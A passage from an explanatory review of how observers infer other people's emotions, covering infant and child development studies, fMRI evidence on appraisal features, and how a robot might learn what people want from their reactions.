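The rating scale can also distort answers. In the 2014 experiments the slider always started in the middle, which might have pulled ratings towards the centre and hidden a rise in happiness as people earned more. The researchers therefore looked at 2,211 app players who had earned money and whose average happiness was below the midpoint. Any pull towards the centre should have raised their ratings, but they rose only from 42 to 43. People may also differ in what they mean by 60 out of 100. Rutledge and colleagues dealt with this by fitting the model to each person separately, and *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* (2024) uses the fitted baseline, w₀, to study depression. Even if Tom understood perfectly how Maya reacts to events, he would need to know her baseline to guess her rating.

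The hardest objection to answer is that people who report their feelings after the event may be partly inferring them. Zaki and colleagues' speakers rated their feelings while watching themselves on video, up to half an hour after telling the story. They remembered things observers could not know, but they could also see their own faces and hear their own words, and they may have filled gaps in memory with an intuitive theory of emotion. If observers share that theory, they could agree with the speaker on an emotion the speaker did not feel at the time.

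Asking people during the event, as Rutledge and colleagues did, reduces the problem but interrupts what they are doing. A researcher could collect reports from the same people both during the event and afterward. If observers' judgments matched the later reports much better than the earlier ones, part of the observers' apparent accuracy would come from the shared theory.

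## Comparing the model with how children learn to reason about emotions

When Tom predicts how Maya will react to her exam result, he considers what she wanted, what she expected and what happened. Adults combine these so quickly and easily that it is hard to tell from their judgements whether wants and beliefs are separate parts of their theory of emotion, as the models assume. Children take years to learn to do this. If at some age they consider a person's wants but not her beliefs, then someone can have one part of the theory without the other.

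### Wants

Infants can't answer questions, but they tend to look longer at events they didn't expect, so researchers measure how long they look. In *Preverbal infants identify emotional reactions that are incongruent with goal outcomes*, Skerry and Spelke (2014) showed 64 infants, half aged eight months and half ten months, a cartoon circle with a face. The circle repeatedly moved to a mat, jumping over a barrier if one was in the way. Then it either cleared the barrier or hit it and tumbled back, and either giggled and smiled or cried and frowned. Infants looked for an average of 13.8 seconds at reactions that didn't fit the outcome and 11.7 seconds at those that did.

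Infants might simply have linked clearing a barrier with laughter. To check, Skerry and Spelke showed another 64 infants the same endings, but the circle had previously wandered with no consistent destination. These infants looked about equally long at both kinds of reaction, so the earlier difference depended on infants working out the circle's goal. In a third experiment, with a ball as the goal, ten-month-olds again noticed the mismatch but eight-month-olds did not.

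The difference came mainly from crying after a success. Infants did not seem surprised by laughter after a failure, which adults rated the strangest of the four combinations. Skerry and Spelke suggest that infants may not yet understand failed goals, or may often have seen people laugh after small failures. They also accept a simpler possible explanation of the whole result, that infants have learned to expect smiles after achieved goals but have no idea of a feeling that connects the two. In that case, infants would represent goals and outcomes, as the model does, but not emotions.

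Recent work gives some reason to be cautious about inferring surprise from infants' reactions. In *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025) measured the pupils of 21 infants aged nine to ten months as they watched unexpected events in four areas, including actions and numbers, and found no clear response common to all four. They didn't test emotional reactions or rely on looking times, so their result doesn't contradict Skerry and Spelke's.

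Inferring what someone wants from their reaction is harder than noticing a mismatch. In 1997 Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik had an experimenter smile at a food that a child disliked and frown at one the child liked. Children of 18 months then gave her the food she had smiled at, while 14-month-olds gave her the one they preferred. According to Hobbs and Spelke (2015), later studies found that even the 18-month-olds' success was fragile.

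The younger children may have understood the smile but assumed too strongly that everyone shares their tastes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child is 95% sure the experimenter likes the same food, and that a smile at the other food is nine times as likely if she doesn't. After the smile, the child should still be 68% sure that she shares the preference, and hand over the wrong food. A child who began only 70% sure should fall to 21% and hand over the right one. The two age groups could therefore reason in the same way from different priors. Saxe and Houlihan point out that adults make a milder version of the same mistake.

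By 20 months, children infer what people want from what they choose, as the inverse planning model does. *Calculated Feelings* (Doan, Friedman and Denison, 2023), a review of how children use probability, describes an experiment in which someone took a few toy ducks from a box of ducks and frogs. Children concluded that she liked ducks if the box held mostly frogs, but not if it held mostly ducks. If four fifths of the toys in a large box are frogs, someone grabbing three at random would get three ducks less than 1% of the time. If four fifths are ducks, this would happen about half the time, so taking three ducks is only weak evidence that she likes them.

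Two-year-olds can predict how someone will feel from what that person wants. Henry Wellman and Jacqueline Woolley tested this in 1990 with a task that *Prosocial Behavior in Toddlerhood* describes. A cardboard character looks for something in one of two places and finds it, finds nothing, or finds a different object. Two- and three-year-olds expect the character to be happy when it gets what it wanted and unhappy when it doesn't. The different object is the most informative case, because a child who thought that finding anything makes people happy would answer wrongly.

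### Beliefs

Children learn to connect emotions to beliefs later than to wishes. *Preschoolers' cognitive flexibility and emotion understanding* (2024) reports that children aged three to six were best at judging emotions that depend on a wish and worst at judging those that depend on a belief. Still, some success with beliefs comes early. In 1989 Paul Harris and colleagues found that three- to five-year-olds expect someone to be happy if she thinks a gift box contains something nice. In 1991 Wellman and Mita Banerjee asked four-year-olds why a boy was surprised that his grandmother's house was purple, and some explained that he "didn't *think* it would be purple".

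Children have more trouble inferring an emotion when it depends on a belief they know is false. Little Red Riding Hood thinks the wolf in the bed is her grandmother, so she shouldn't be afraid yet. Bradmetz and Schneider (1999) found that children who knew what she believed often still said she was afraid. Asaba, Ong and Gweon (2019), in *Integrating Expectations and Outcomes*, describe a similar case in which Maxi thinks he has a full bar of chocolate, but someone has taken it. Children of six or seven can easily say what Maxi believes, yet they say he feels unhappy.

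One explanation is that judging how Maxi feels takes an extra step. After working out what he believes, a child has to compare that belief, instead of the real outcome, with what he wants. A model would make the same mistake if it represented beliefs and wants correctly but had no arrow from beliefs to emotions, because it would calculate his feelings from the fact that the chocolate is gone.

The child's own feelings may also make it harder to judge what someone else feels. *The link between emotion comprehension and cognitive perspective taking* (2023) describes a task in which a wolf watches a bunny that has its back turned and is happily eating a carrot. A child who is afraid for the bunny has to keep that fear out of the answer. This can't be the only difficulty, since children also struggle with the story about Maxi's chocolate, which isn't frightening.

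The usual test questions may underestimate what younger children understand. Moll, Kane and McGowan (2016) point out that these tasks ask for a calm judgement, although small children are easily moved by what happens to others. A toddler might grow tense as Maxi walks towards the empty cupboard, long before the child can say how Maxi will feel.

Researchers disagree most about surprise. Some think four- and five-year-olds know that people are surprised when their beliefs turn out false. Ted Ruffman and Thomas Keenan argued in 1996 that younger children take "surprise" to mean something pleasant, such as a present. When Ruffman and Keenan controlled for how pleasant the outcome was, children under seven couldn't connect surprise to beliefs. On their account, younger children infer surprise from ignorance, so they expect someone who didn't know what was in a box to be surprised by its contents,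 whatever that person believed.

### Expectations

A stricter test gives two people the same outcome but different expectations, so the outcome alone isn't enough to tell how each person feels. Asaba and colleagues used a bowling game. Sally's ball heads for the gutter but curves back and knocks down three of six pins. Annie's ball heads straight for the pins but curves away, also knocking down three. Sally should be happier, because she did better than she expected.

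Children then rated how happy each bowler felt, on an eight-point scale in the first experiment and a six-point scale in the others.

| Experiment | Four-year-olds: Sally, Annie | Five-year-olds: Sally, Annie |
|---|---|---|
| Told what each bowler expected (36 children) | 5.39, 5.11 | 5.83, 4.72 |
| Told nothing about expectations (40) | 4.70, 4.85 | 4.80, 4.30 |
| Told nothing, rated after a second viewing (64) | 4.50, 4.50 | 4.63, 4.00 |

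When Asaba and colleagues asked children directly which bowler was happier, only the five-year-olds tended to choose Sally. They chose her 63% to 67% of the time, which was not reliably better than chance in any one experiment. Over the three experiments, however, 45 of 70 chose her, and guessing would produce a split that uneven only about 2% of the time. Children in the third experiment already knew where each ball would end up by the second viewing, so they couldn't have been reporting their own surprise.

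Asaba and colleagues also credit four-year-olds with a basic grasp of expectations, but their first experiment is weak evidence for it. Children rated each bowler while the ball was still rolling and again at the end. Four-year-olds raised Sally's rating by 2.44 points and lowered Annie's by 0.83. A child who ignored expectations and rated three pins at about 5.25 would do nearly the same, because Sally started at 3 and Annie at 6. That child's two adjustments would add up to 3 points, compared with 3.3 for the four-year-olds, 4.1 for the five-year-olds and 4.7 for the adults.

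The change between four and five is probably less abrupt than it looks in the table. Across all the children, age was only weakly correlated with the difference between the two ratings (0.14), and within each age group it was not correlated. Children's use of expectations also depends on the task. In a 2017 study by Lara and colleagues, characters expected to win a big teddy bear in a raffle, or expected not to, and then won a small one. Only the eight- to ten-year-olds took these expectations into account. Asaba and colleagues suggest that a rolling ball gives children an obvious reason for the bowler's expectation, but the raffle does not.

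Children also learn to use odds to judge how someone feels. In one experiment that Doan and colleagues review, two girls each got a red gumball, one from a machine with mostly red gumballs and the other from a machine with mostly black ones. Seven-year-olds said the second girl would be more surprised, five-year-olds guessed, and four-year-olds chose the first girl. But children use odds to judge happiness from about age five. They think a girl who gets two nice gumballs and two nasty ones is less happy if the machine held mostly nice ones.

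Belief-desire theory doesn't easily explain this order, because it treats surprise as the simplest emotion, one that depends only on an earlier belief. Understanding that someone is happy with a disappointing result also requires considering what they wanted and what else could have happened, yet children manage it sooner. Another experiment suggests that the link between belief and surprise is even weaker. Six-year-olds judged surprise correctly if the researchers first asked them how likely each girl was to get a red gumball. Asking what each girl *thought* she would get didn't help, even though the children answered that question correctly.

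In another study, a girl won an ordinary balloon and only afterwards learned how likely she had been to win a special one. Six-year-olds thought she would be more disappointed if the odds had been good. Her expectations before the draw were the same either way, so those expectations can't explain the children's judgments. Doan and colleagues conclude that children use the odds to decide how much weight to give to what might have happened. The Split or Steal model also weights an alternative by its probability, but takes that probability from what the player believed before the reveal. To fit the balloon study, a model would have to use the odds themselves or what the girl believes after learning them.

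Children may also represent beliefs more crudely than the models do. Before the age of eight or nine, according to Doan and colleagues, children don't seem to grasp that people can be more or less sure of something. Most four-year-olds say that someone who has seen a toy and someone who hasn't are equally certain of its colour. A model of a young observer might therefore need beliefs that are either held or not held, with the odds stored separately.

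### From a reaction back to its cause

Wu, Muentener and Schulz (2017), in *One- to four-year-olds connect diverse positive emotional vocalizations to their probable causes*, recorded the sounds that adults made at pictures of funny faces, desserts, light-up toys, cute babies and crying babies. Children then saw two pictures, heard one sound and chose the picture they thought a doll was looking at. Two-year-olds were right 60% of the time, three-year-olds 68% and four-year-olds 90%, about the same as adults (88%). Chance was 50%. All five sounds were positive or consoling, so telling good feelings from bad ones wouldn't have helped.

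Children too young to answer looked slightly more at the picture that matched a sound. Those aged 18 to 23 months looked at it 55% of the time, and 53% in a replication. Children aged 12 to 17 months were at chance at first. They also reached 53% when the researchers simplified the task by playing only one sound with each pair of pictures.

Two further experiments tested whether infants look for a cause they can't see. An adult peered into a box and said "Aww!", as if at something cute, or "Mmm!", as if at something tasty. The infant then reached in and pulled out a toy that did or didn't match the sound. Infants of 12 to 17 months kept searching the box for 4.2 seconds after pulling out the wrong toy, compared with 2.3 seconds after the right one. In the second experiment, which used "Whoa!" instead of "Mmm!", the times were 3.8 and 2.5 seconds. The first difference narrowly missed statistical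 significance, and the second narrowly reached it. However, infants in the second experiment were no more likely to search at all after pulling out the wrong toy than after the right one.

The researchers argue that the infants can't merely have been matching a sound to an object in view, because the sound's likely cause never appeared. The infants seemed to infer that something else was in the box. But the adult's wants never varied, so the infants could have done this by knowing that "Mmm!" goes with food, without considering what the adult wanted.

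*Inferring Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Reactions to Anticipated and Observed Events* (Wu and Schulz, 2017) tested whether children can infer what someone wants and believes together. In the study, 122 children, with an average age of five, saw a character's face before and after an outcome. If the character looked pleased both times or displeased both times, children worked out what she wanted but not consistently what she had believed. If her expression changed, the older children worked out both and the younger ones only what she wanted. Adults worked out both in every condition.

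The children saw two reactions, which were enough evidence for adults, so they must have had difficulty because they lacked part of the theory or couldn't apply it. The adults who saw only Grace's final reaction, by contrast, could have had difficulty because they lacked evidence.

Surprised faces don't seem to help children much in inferring what someone believed. Wu, Baker and colleagues (2015), in *Children's ability to infer beliefs and desires from emotional reactions*, tested children with an average age of 5.9, who succeeded whether or not the expression changed. The children assumed that a happy character had been right and an unhappy one wrong, rather than taking surprise as a sign that the character had been wrong. This is a sensible assumption about people who act on their beliefs, since plans based on true beliefs usually turn out better. It fails for Maya, who was sure she had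 failed her exam and is delighted to find she was mistaken. Ong and colleagues wrote in 2018 that preschoolers associate a surprised expression with a mismatch between belief and reality. That claim fits the explanations children gave for the purple house better than it fits these results.

Even infants learn something from other people's surprise, however. Infants of 12 to 18 months usually look longer at an improbable outcome than a probable one. *Expecting the Unexpected* (2024) reports that this difference shrank or reversed after another person had looked surprised, perhaps because the infants took the surprise as a hint that something unlikely had happened. They would not need any idea of what the other person had believed to make that inference.

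Older children use one person's surprise to judge another person's ability. In *When Success Is Surprising* (Asaba, Wu and colleagues, 2025), two students got the same result, but their teacher was surprised by only one of them. Ninety children aged six to eight chose which student was better at the task. When both students succeeded, the children tended to choose the one who hadn't surprised the teacher. When both failed, they tended to choose the one who had. To do this by reverse appraisal, a child has to infer the teacher's expectation from the surprise, and then the student's ability from that expectation.

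Children can also make some inferences in both directions. *Children's Reasoning About Empathy and Social Relationships* (2023) found that children inferred how two people were related from whether one shared the other's feelings, and used the relationship to predict how one would react to the other's good news. They expected similar sympathy after bad news whatever the relationship.

### Scripts or a theory?

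James Russell and Sherri Widen explain much of this development without assuming that children have an intuitive theory. On their account, children learn scripts, which are familiar sequences such as getting a present and being happy. They begin with one script for good feelings and one for bad, then gradually divide these into more specific ones. Preschoolers tend to predict that someone in a frightening situation will feel bad, but they call the feeling sadness, which fits this account.

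In the model's terms, a script is what remains when an observer averages over everything a person might want and believe:

P(emotion | event) = Σ P(emotion | event, want, belief) × P(want, belief).

The two accounts therefore differ only when someone wants or believes something unusual. In another of Harris and colleagues' tests, three-year-olds said that someone given a soda would be happy if she had wanted one but sad if she had wanted milk. A script about receiving drinks would predict the same feeling both times. The bowlers are a harder test because they want the same thing and get the same result, and the gumball machines use odds that a child is unlikely to have encountered in any familiar sequence.

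A defender of scripts could add desire to the script, as in "wants something, gets it, is happy". Doan and colleagues would reply that this is no longer a script, because it applies to any object and specifies what the feeling depends on. The disagreement is then partly about what counts as a script, and it is more useful to ask how general a child's rules are.

Children make some of the mistakes we would expect if they used scripts. Wolves frighten people, so a child following a script will say that Red Riding Hood is afraid, whatever she believes. The same children may use a theory to reason about wants but fall back on scripts when a belief is false. Doan and colleagues hold that children use both theories and scripts. They note that autistic children often struggle to infer emotions from mental states but can infer them accurately from familiar events, which suggests that the two methods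 are partly independent. The models described so far contain no scripts, although Tom may well use one when a colleague he barely knows gets a promotion.

Comparing children from different cultures would be another way to separate the accounts. Scripts should vary with the events children see and the reactions that usually follow, while the link between getting what one wants and being happy should vary less. Skerry and Spelke's infants lived in and around Boston, Wu, Muentener and Schulz recruited at a children's museum, and Asaba, Ong and Gweon's bowling studies used a university preschool. Children elsewhere may succeed at different ages, particularly on tasks they can solve with a script.

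## Looking for appraisal features in the brain

So far, the evidence about how people judge others' emotions has come from observers' ratings and choices and, for infants, how long they look. This evidence can show that Tom predicts anger when somebody is to blame for Maya's bad news, but it is less good at showing whether he considers blame when making this prediction or has simply learned which events make people angry. Some neuroscientists have therefore scanned observers' brains while they judged what someone else felt, to see whether brain activity varies with the features that appraisal theorists list.

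### Which stories produce similar activity?

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, a rough sign of activity, in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. While Tom reads a story about Maya, some voxels in a region become more active than others, forming a pattern. A researcher can't read "someone else's fault" directly from this pattern, but can measure how much the patterns differ between each pair of stories and test which description of the stories best predicts those differences. Researchers call this *representational similarity analysis*.

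Suppose Tom reads three stories about Maya. In the first, her manager deliberately blocks her promotion (anger). In the second, she waits for the result of a medical scan (fear). In the third, she breaks a friend's laptop (guilt). On scales from 1 to 10, all three stories score 2 for pleasantness, and they score 8, 9 and 5 for arousal. They score 9, 2 and 2 for "someone else did this on purpose" and 2, 2 and 8 for "she is responsible". The table gives the straight-line distance between each pair of stories on each set of scales, along with invented distances for the brain.

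| Pair of stories | Valence and arousal | The two appraisals | Activity patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger and fear | 1 | 7 | 0.8 |
| Anger and guilt | 3 | 9.2 | 1.1 |
| Fear and guilt | 4 | 6 | 0.5 |

The researcher then compares the rows two at a time, checking whether the pair that is further apart in a description is also further apart in the brain. The appraisals match the brain in all three comparisons, and valence and arousal in only one. Kendall's tau, a common summary, is the number of matches minus the number of mismatches, divided by the number of comparisons. It is 1 for the appraisals and −0.33 for valence and arousal.

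The method fits no weights, so a description with many features has no automatic advantage. But it also counts every feature equally, so a description with the right features in the wrong proportions can do worse than another.

### Twenty emotions in 200 stories

Skerry and Saxe (2015), in *Neural Representations of Emotion Are Organized around Abstract Event Features*, used this method with 22 people, who read 200 short stories in a scanner, ten for each of 20 emotions, including jealousy, guilt, pride and nostalgia. In one story, an airline loses Caitlin's luggage, which holds the camping gear she needs for her trip, and refuses to compensate her. Each story appeared for 13 seconds, and the reader then rated the intensity of the character's experience from 1 to 4. The rating task kept readers thinking about the character's feelings without making them name an emotion.

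Other people, recruited online, chose the intended emotion from the list of 20 for 65% of the stories, compared with 5% by chance. (The later review by Saxe and Houlihan gives 63%.) Another 250 people rated the stories so that the researchers could compare three descriptions of them:

- 38 event features drawn from appraisal theories, such as whether someone caused the situation intentionally or by accident
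- how happy, sad, angry, afraid, disgusted and surprised the character was, the six *basic emotions* that some theorists treat as the building blocks of all others
- valence and arousal

A classifier that used only the 38 event features chose the right emotion for 57% of stories it had not been trained on. It did much better than one that used valence and arousal. It also did significantly better than one that used the six basic emotions, though the evidence for that difference was weaker (p = 0.03).

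To choose which brain regions to study, the researchers located each reader's *theory-of-mind network*, the regions that respond more to stories about a person's false belief than to stories about an out-of-date photograph. The network includes parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and the temporoparietal junction, above and behind each ear. Using activity in either the dorsal (upper) or the middle part of the medial prefrontal cortex, a classifier distinguished clearly pleasant stories from clearly unpleasant ones about 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. With all 20 emotions, its accuracy was above the 5% chance level in every region of the network but far below people's 65%. A search of the whole brain found information about the 20 emotions almost only in this network.

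Accuracy above 5% is weaker evidence of fine distinctions than it seems. If a region perfectly separated good feelings from bad ones but carried no other information, a classifier could pick the correct group and then guess at random within it. It would be right 10% of the time, twice the chance level, however the 20 emotions divided into good and bad. Skerry and Saxe recognised that a single dimension could produce their classification results, so they also compared the patterns.

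| Description of the stories | Tau, dorsal part | Tau, middle part |
|---|---|---|
| 38 event features | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Valence and arousal | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Six basic emotions | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Which emotions people confused | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Which words the stories shared | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| All 20 emotions equally different | 0.02 | 0.01 |

In both regions, the event features perform statistically significantly better than every alternative, including three that are not in the table (reading ease, sentence complexity and rated intensity). The rows on confusions and equal differences rule out the possibility that the event features did better just because they distinguish the 20 emotions best.

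The margins are small, though. A tau of 0.08 means the description agreed with the brain in 54% of comparisons, and 0.06 means 53%. Individual scans are noisy, which lowers every number in the table. For the whole group, tau for the event features was 0.28 in the dorsal part (64% agreement) and 0.21 in the middle part (about 60%).

In the rest of the network, the event features usually scored highest but did not reliably beat every rival. The exception was the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where shared words scored highest. Ten of the 38 features, chosen because they captured most of the variation in the ratings, scored 0.08 and 0.05, so observers may not need all 38.

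The researchers also averaged the ten stories for each emotion before the analysis, so it compared emotions rather than single stories. The result shows that anger and guilt differ in these regions roughly as their usual causes do, but not that a reader's brain works out who lost Caitlin's luggage. A region that stored a concept of each emotion, with similar concepts for emotions that have similar causes, would give the same result.

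Skerry and Saxe suggest that these regions may hold general knowledge about events, which people use for many kinds of inference, not only about emotion. Miao, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Common and distinct neural correlates of social interaction processing*, scanned 90 people as they read and listened to stories. In the theory-of-mind regions, activity that rose with reasoning about minds overlapped with activity that rose with social interaction. Some emotions may therefore produce similar activity there because the stories about them involve similar social interactions.

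### Faces and situations

In the causal graph from the 2018 review by Ong and colleagues, an outcome and a face are both evidence about the same hidden emotion. If observers' brains work something like this, some region should respond similarly to good news for Maya and to her smile.

Skerry and Saxe (2014) had already tested this in *A Common Neural Code for Perceived and Inferred Emotion*. People in a scanner watched moving faces with positive or negative expressions, and short animations in which only the situation revealed whether a character would feel good or bad. A classifier trained on activity in parts of the medial prefrontal cortex to tell positive from negative emotions in the faces could also do so for the animations, and vice versa. In one subregion, the same pattern appeared when people had emotional experiences themselves.

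The graph predicts this result, but the test covered only good and bad. A region that responds to how good or bad anything is would also pass this test, and the overlap with people's own experiences makes that explanation harder to rule out.

The shared code may also depend on what people are trying to do. *Modality-specific brain representations during automatic processing of face, voice and body expressions* reports modality-specific representations in people whose task had nothing to do with recognising emotions, and notes that earlier evidence for shared codes came from people who were asked to recognise them. Dricu and Frühholz (2019), in *A neurocognitive model of perceptual decision‐making on emotional signals*, combined 30 years of imaging studies and found that labelling, matching and rating expressions each relied on distinct brain structures, although the left amygdala responded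 in all three tasks. So the shared code may appear only when an observer is deliberately working out what someone feels. Tom usually is, but the evidence for a shared code may not extend to expressions he notices in passing.

Saxe and Houlihan distinguish perceiving an expression, which they say depends especially on the superior temporal sulcus, from attributing a specific emotion, which they say depends on the theory-of-mind regions. They add that neurodegenerative disorders can affect the two abilities separately. This fits models that treat the link between emotions and faces separately from the link between events and emotions.

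Imaging studies have also begun to examine faces that clash with their situation, such as a man crying at his own wedding. Biró, Cserjési and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Theory of Mind*, showed 53 people a cropped picture of a person and then the whole scene. An earlier analysis of 31 people had found that two theory-of-mind regions, the temporoparietal junction and the precuneus, responded more to whole scenes than to cropped pictures. The 2025 study tested whether the theory-of-mind network is more active when the scene reverses the meaning of the face.

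The design makes any such difference hard to interpret. The matching pictures came from a standard research collection and the clashing ones from the internet, with only 12 of each, so the two sets may differ in other ways. Participants also reported how the pictures made them feel, not what the person in the scene felt. A better test would use the rule for combining cues to calculate how much the face and scene disagree in each picture, then check whether activity rises with the disagreement.

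### Three dimensions instead of 38

Diana Tamir, Mark Thornton and colleagues began with mental states in general, such as planning, exhaustion and anger. Thornton explains in *Pop summary of Tamir, Thornton, Contreras & Mitchell (2016) PNAS* how they reduced 16 dimensions from existing theories to four that did not overlap. These were rationality (how rational or emotional a state is), social impact (how intense and social it is), valence, and how purely mental and uniquely human the state is.

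People in a scanner then saw the names of 60 states, each with two scenarios, and chose the scenario that would cause more of that state in another person. For embarrassment, one pair was forgetting someone's name and accidentally snorting while laughing. Every dimension except the last predicted which states produced similar brain activity. Together, those three explained an estimated 47% or so of how the brain represents the states, after correcting for noise.

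*People represent mental states in terms of rationality, social impact, and valence* (2020) pooled four scanning studies with more than 113 people. Out of 58 candidate dimensions, the three in its title gave the best account and explained over 80% of the reliable variation. That percentage can't be compared with a tau of 0.08, which is a different kind of statistic and an uncorrected score for individual scans.

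According to both research programmes, activity in brain regions used for thinking about minds carries information about other people's feelings. This information includes valence, but valence and arousal are not enough to describe it. The programmes differ on how many dimensions are needed and what the dimensions describe. Tamir and Thornton's three dimensions describe a mental state, such as how rational anger is, while the appraisal features describe an event, such as who caused it.

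Some of the disagreement probably comes from the materials. Sixty states that range from planning to fury differ so much in rationality that this dimension is bound to matter, whereas Skerry and Saxe used only emotions, which vary less in rationality. *Brain-wide representation of social knowledge* suggests that one of its own dimensions, how likeable or socially desirable something is, may be related to the 2016 study's social impact dimension, so the label on a dimension depends partly on what people were asked to think about. A fair comparison would score both descriptions on both sets of materials.

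The event features have an advantage when someone's situation changes. According to *Modeling the Predictive Social Mind* (2018), people predict what others will think and do partly from how close together states lie on these dimensions. If Maya is nervous before her exam, the map shows which states are near nervousness. But how she feels an hour later depends on whether she passed, and the map doesn't include the result.

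Skerry and Saxe acknowledge that a list of event features can also miss the order of events. Someone who eats a whole cake and then vows to stick to a diet feels different from someone who makes the vow and then eats the cake, but both can have the same list of features. Skerry and Saxe suggest that structured causal models, like the ones used for inverse planning, may be needed to capture the order.

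*Neural representations of situations and mental states* proposes another description, in which the brain represents a state as the sum of the actions it makes likely. On this view, anger and guilt would differ because anger leads people to confront others and guilt leads them to apologise. Since actions follow from appraisals, the two descriptions will often predict the same patterns of brain activity. But across all the voxels involved in thinking about mental states, similar actions did not significantly predict similar patterns.

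The simplest map, a plane with valence on one axis and arousal on the other, also has new support. Ma and Kragel (2026), in *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, scanned 18 people who watched one facial expression change into another, or read two phrases in turn, and then judged whether valence or arousal had risen, fallen or stayed the same. Each change is a movement in some direction across the plane.

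When people move through physical space, fMRI signals in some brain regions repeat every 60° of direction, which researchers take as a sign of a grid-like map. Ma and Kragel found this sixfold pattern in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex for movements between emotions. Activity there was slightly more alike for directions that lined up with the same grid (a correlation of 0.080) than for directions that didn't (0.073). When they built the plane of emotions from ratings of valence and arousal, the pattern carried over between faces and phrases. When they built it from ratings of emotion categories, the pattern carried over from phrases to faces but not from faces to phrases.

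This need not contradict the 2015 result. The ventromedial region was the only part of the network where the event features did not perform best. Ma and Kragel's participants were also told to watch for valence and arousal, and a two-dimensional plane can't reveal a third dimension. Observers may use a coarse map to follow how a feeling changes and finer distinctions to work out why it arose.

### Calculated appraisals and Bayes' rule

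People rated the 38 event features after reading the whole story, so the ratings have the same two weaknesses as Scherer and Meuleman's. They may reflect an emotion the rater had already decided on, and they leave out the step from the event to the appraisal.

Calculated appraisals would avoid both problems. A researcher could scan people as they watched *Split or Steal*, use Houlihan and colleagues' 2023 model to compute 19 appraisals for each game, and test whether these predict the activity patterns better than the money won or people's own ratings. Because the appraisals change with the pot and with both players' choices, the test could compare two players who both feel envy, which an average over ten stories can't do. Rutledge and colleagues have already applied a happiness equation that uses calculated prediction errors to people in a scanner, but those people were rating their own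 happiness, not someone else's.

Even a good match would show only that a region's activity reflects certain distinctions, not that the brain uses them or how it arrives at them. Ma and Kragel acknowledge that their own data don't show whether the brain uses the distinctions, and add that researchers would have to disturb the region to find out whether it is necessary. Skerry and Saxe averaged the activity over each trial, so we can't tell from their patterns whether readers considered the character's wants before or after the outcome.

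A match doesn't show that an observer is right, either. *Neural signatures of emotional inference and experience align during social consensus* describes a pattern of brain activity that tracked 100 observers' moment-to-moment judgements of how intense storytellers' emotions were. The pattern predicted those judgements better than it predicted the "ground truth" about the storytellers.

Defenders of Bayesian models usually reply that the models make no claim about mechanisms. If so, most imaging results can't count against the models, but they also give them little support. Stronger support requires a riskier prediction, such as one from the exam example. When Maya looks downcast, Tom should be much surer that she failed if she is an ordinary student than if she is a star. A brain region that represents his conclusion should therefore respond differently in the two cases, while a region that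 represents only what a downcast face usually means should respond the same way. Finding both kinds of region would suggest that the brain represents priors and likelihoods separately and then combines them, although a brain that had memorised the right answer for every combination could produce the same results.

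## Learning what people want from their reactions

We can learn a lot about people's tastes from what they choose. But *goal-only inference*, which works out what people want from their actions alone, needs cases where they could have done something else. Gelpí and colleagues describe a walker who sets out for a Japanese restaurant, finds it closed and turns back. Setting out is evidence of the walker's tastes, but turning back is not, because anyone would have done the same. In another version, the restaurant is open and the walker still turns back. The researchers' method put the probability that the walker liked Japanese food best at 48.4% in the first version and 0.3% in the second.

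A person's reaction can show what she likes even when she had no choice. Suppose a flight attendant has nothing left but tomato juice, and Maya is thirsty enough to drink it whether she likes it or not. Her drinking it shouldn't change Tom's belief about whether she likes tomato juice. Then she takes a sip and grimaces. If she grimaces at 90% of the drinks she dislikes and 10% of those she likes, the grimace multiplies the odds that she dislikes tomato juice by nine. If Tom began with even odds, he should now be 90% sure that she dislikes it.

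Reactions can also correct what a choice suggests. Suppose Maya picked the juice from a full trolley, and that she is four times as likely to pick it if she likes it as if she doesn't. If Tom starts from even odds, her choice makes him 80% sure that she likes it, but her grimace lowers this to 31%. She may have expected it to taste different, or she may regret the choice. An assistant that recorded only her order would suggest tomato juice on the next flight. Reactions also provide evidence of what people want when nobody on the plane chose the event, such as when Maya smiles at a cancelled connection.

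Actions still have advantages over facial expressions. If Maya pays $5 to swap the juice for water, Tom learns how much she minds the juice, which he couldn't learn from a grimace. Expressions are also easier to fake, so if a friend had made the juice, Tom would learn little from a polite smile.

### From a reaction to a want

Suppose a kitchen robot hands Maya a coffee and she frowns. To learn what she wants, the robot has to work through several steps, and it can make a mistake at each one.

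| Step | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Note what she expected | Taking relief that nothing went wrong for delight at the service |
| Tie the reaction to the right event | Blaming the coffee for a frown at her phone |
| Infer the appraisal | Reading surprise or concentration as dislike |
| Update the estimate of her wants | Deciding that she dislikes coffee when this cup was cold |
| Ask when unsure | Guessing silently, or asking about every cup |

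Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for three weeks and recorded 49 customers. The robot made 43 errors, some of them planned, and people reacted to all but one. Expectations strongly affected their reactions. Three of the seven customers who came back reacted when the robot did *not* repeat an earlier mistake, as in "oh it worked this time". Some people also mistook correct behaviour for an error, such as the robot using two cups to protect customers' hands from the hot coffee.

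Finding the right event was harder. Customers smiled at 60% of the errors, but they also smiled at other times in 62% of the visits, often at friends, phones or passers-by. Grimaces and attempts to help the robot were more reliable signs because they occurred only with errors, but people grimaced at 21% of errors and tried to help with 44%. The first reaction came an average of 19 seconds after the error, with wide variation, so a robot that watched for only two seconds after an error would miss many reactions.

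To infer the appraisal, a robot also has to know what the person is doing. Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026), in *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, compared two ways of describing people's emotions as a robot handed them craft materials. One combined a standard face classifier with software that names objects, and the other used Gemini 2.5, which takes in the whole scene. Observers mostly saw concentration or contentment. The classifier's descriptions were too negative by 0.43 on a scale from −1 to 1, which fits the fact that such software is known to mistake a focused frown for anger. Gemini's were too positive by 0.46 to 0.58, so a robot relying on it might miss real annoyance.

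The robot should consider all the wants that could explain a reaction when it updates its estimate. Suppose it starts with a 2% chance that Maya dislikes coffee, a 20% chance that she wants this cup hotter, a 10% chance that she wants milk and a 68% chance that the cup suits her. She frowns with probability 0.9 in the first three cases and 0.1 in the last. After a frown, the chances are about 5%, 51%, 25% and 19%. The best guess is that she wants the cup hotter, but that guess would be wrong about half the time.

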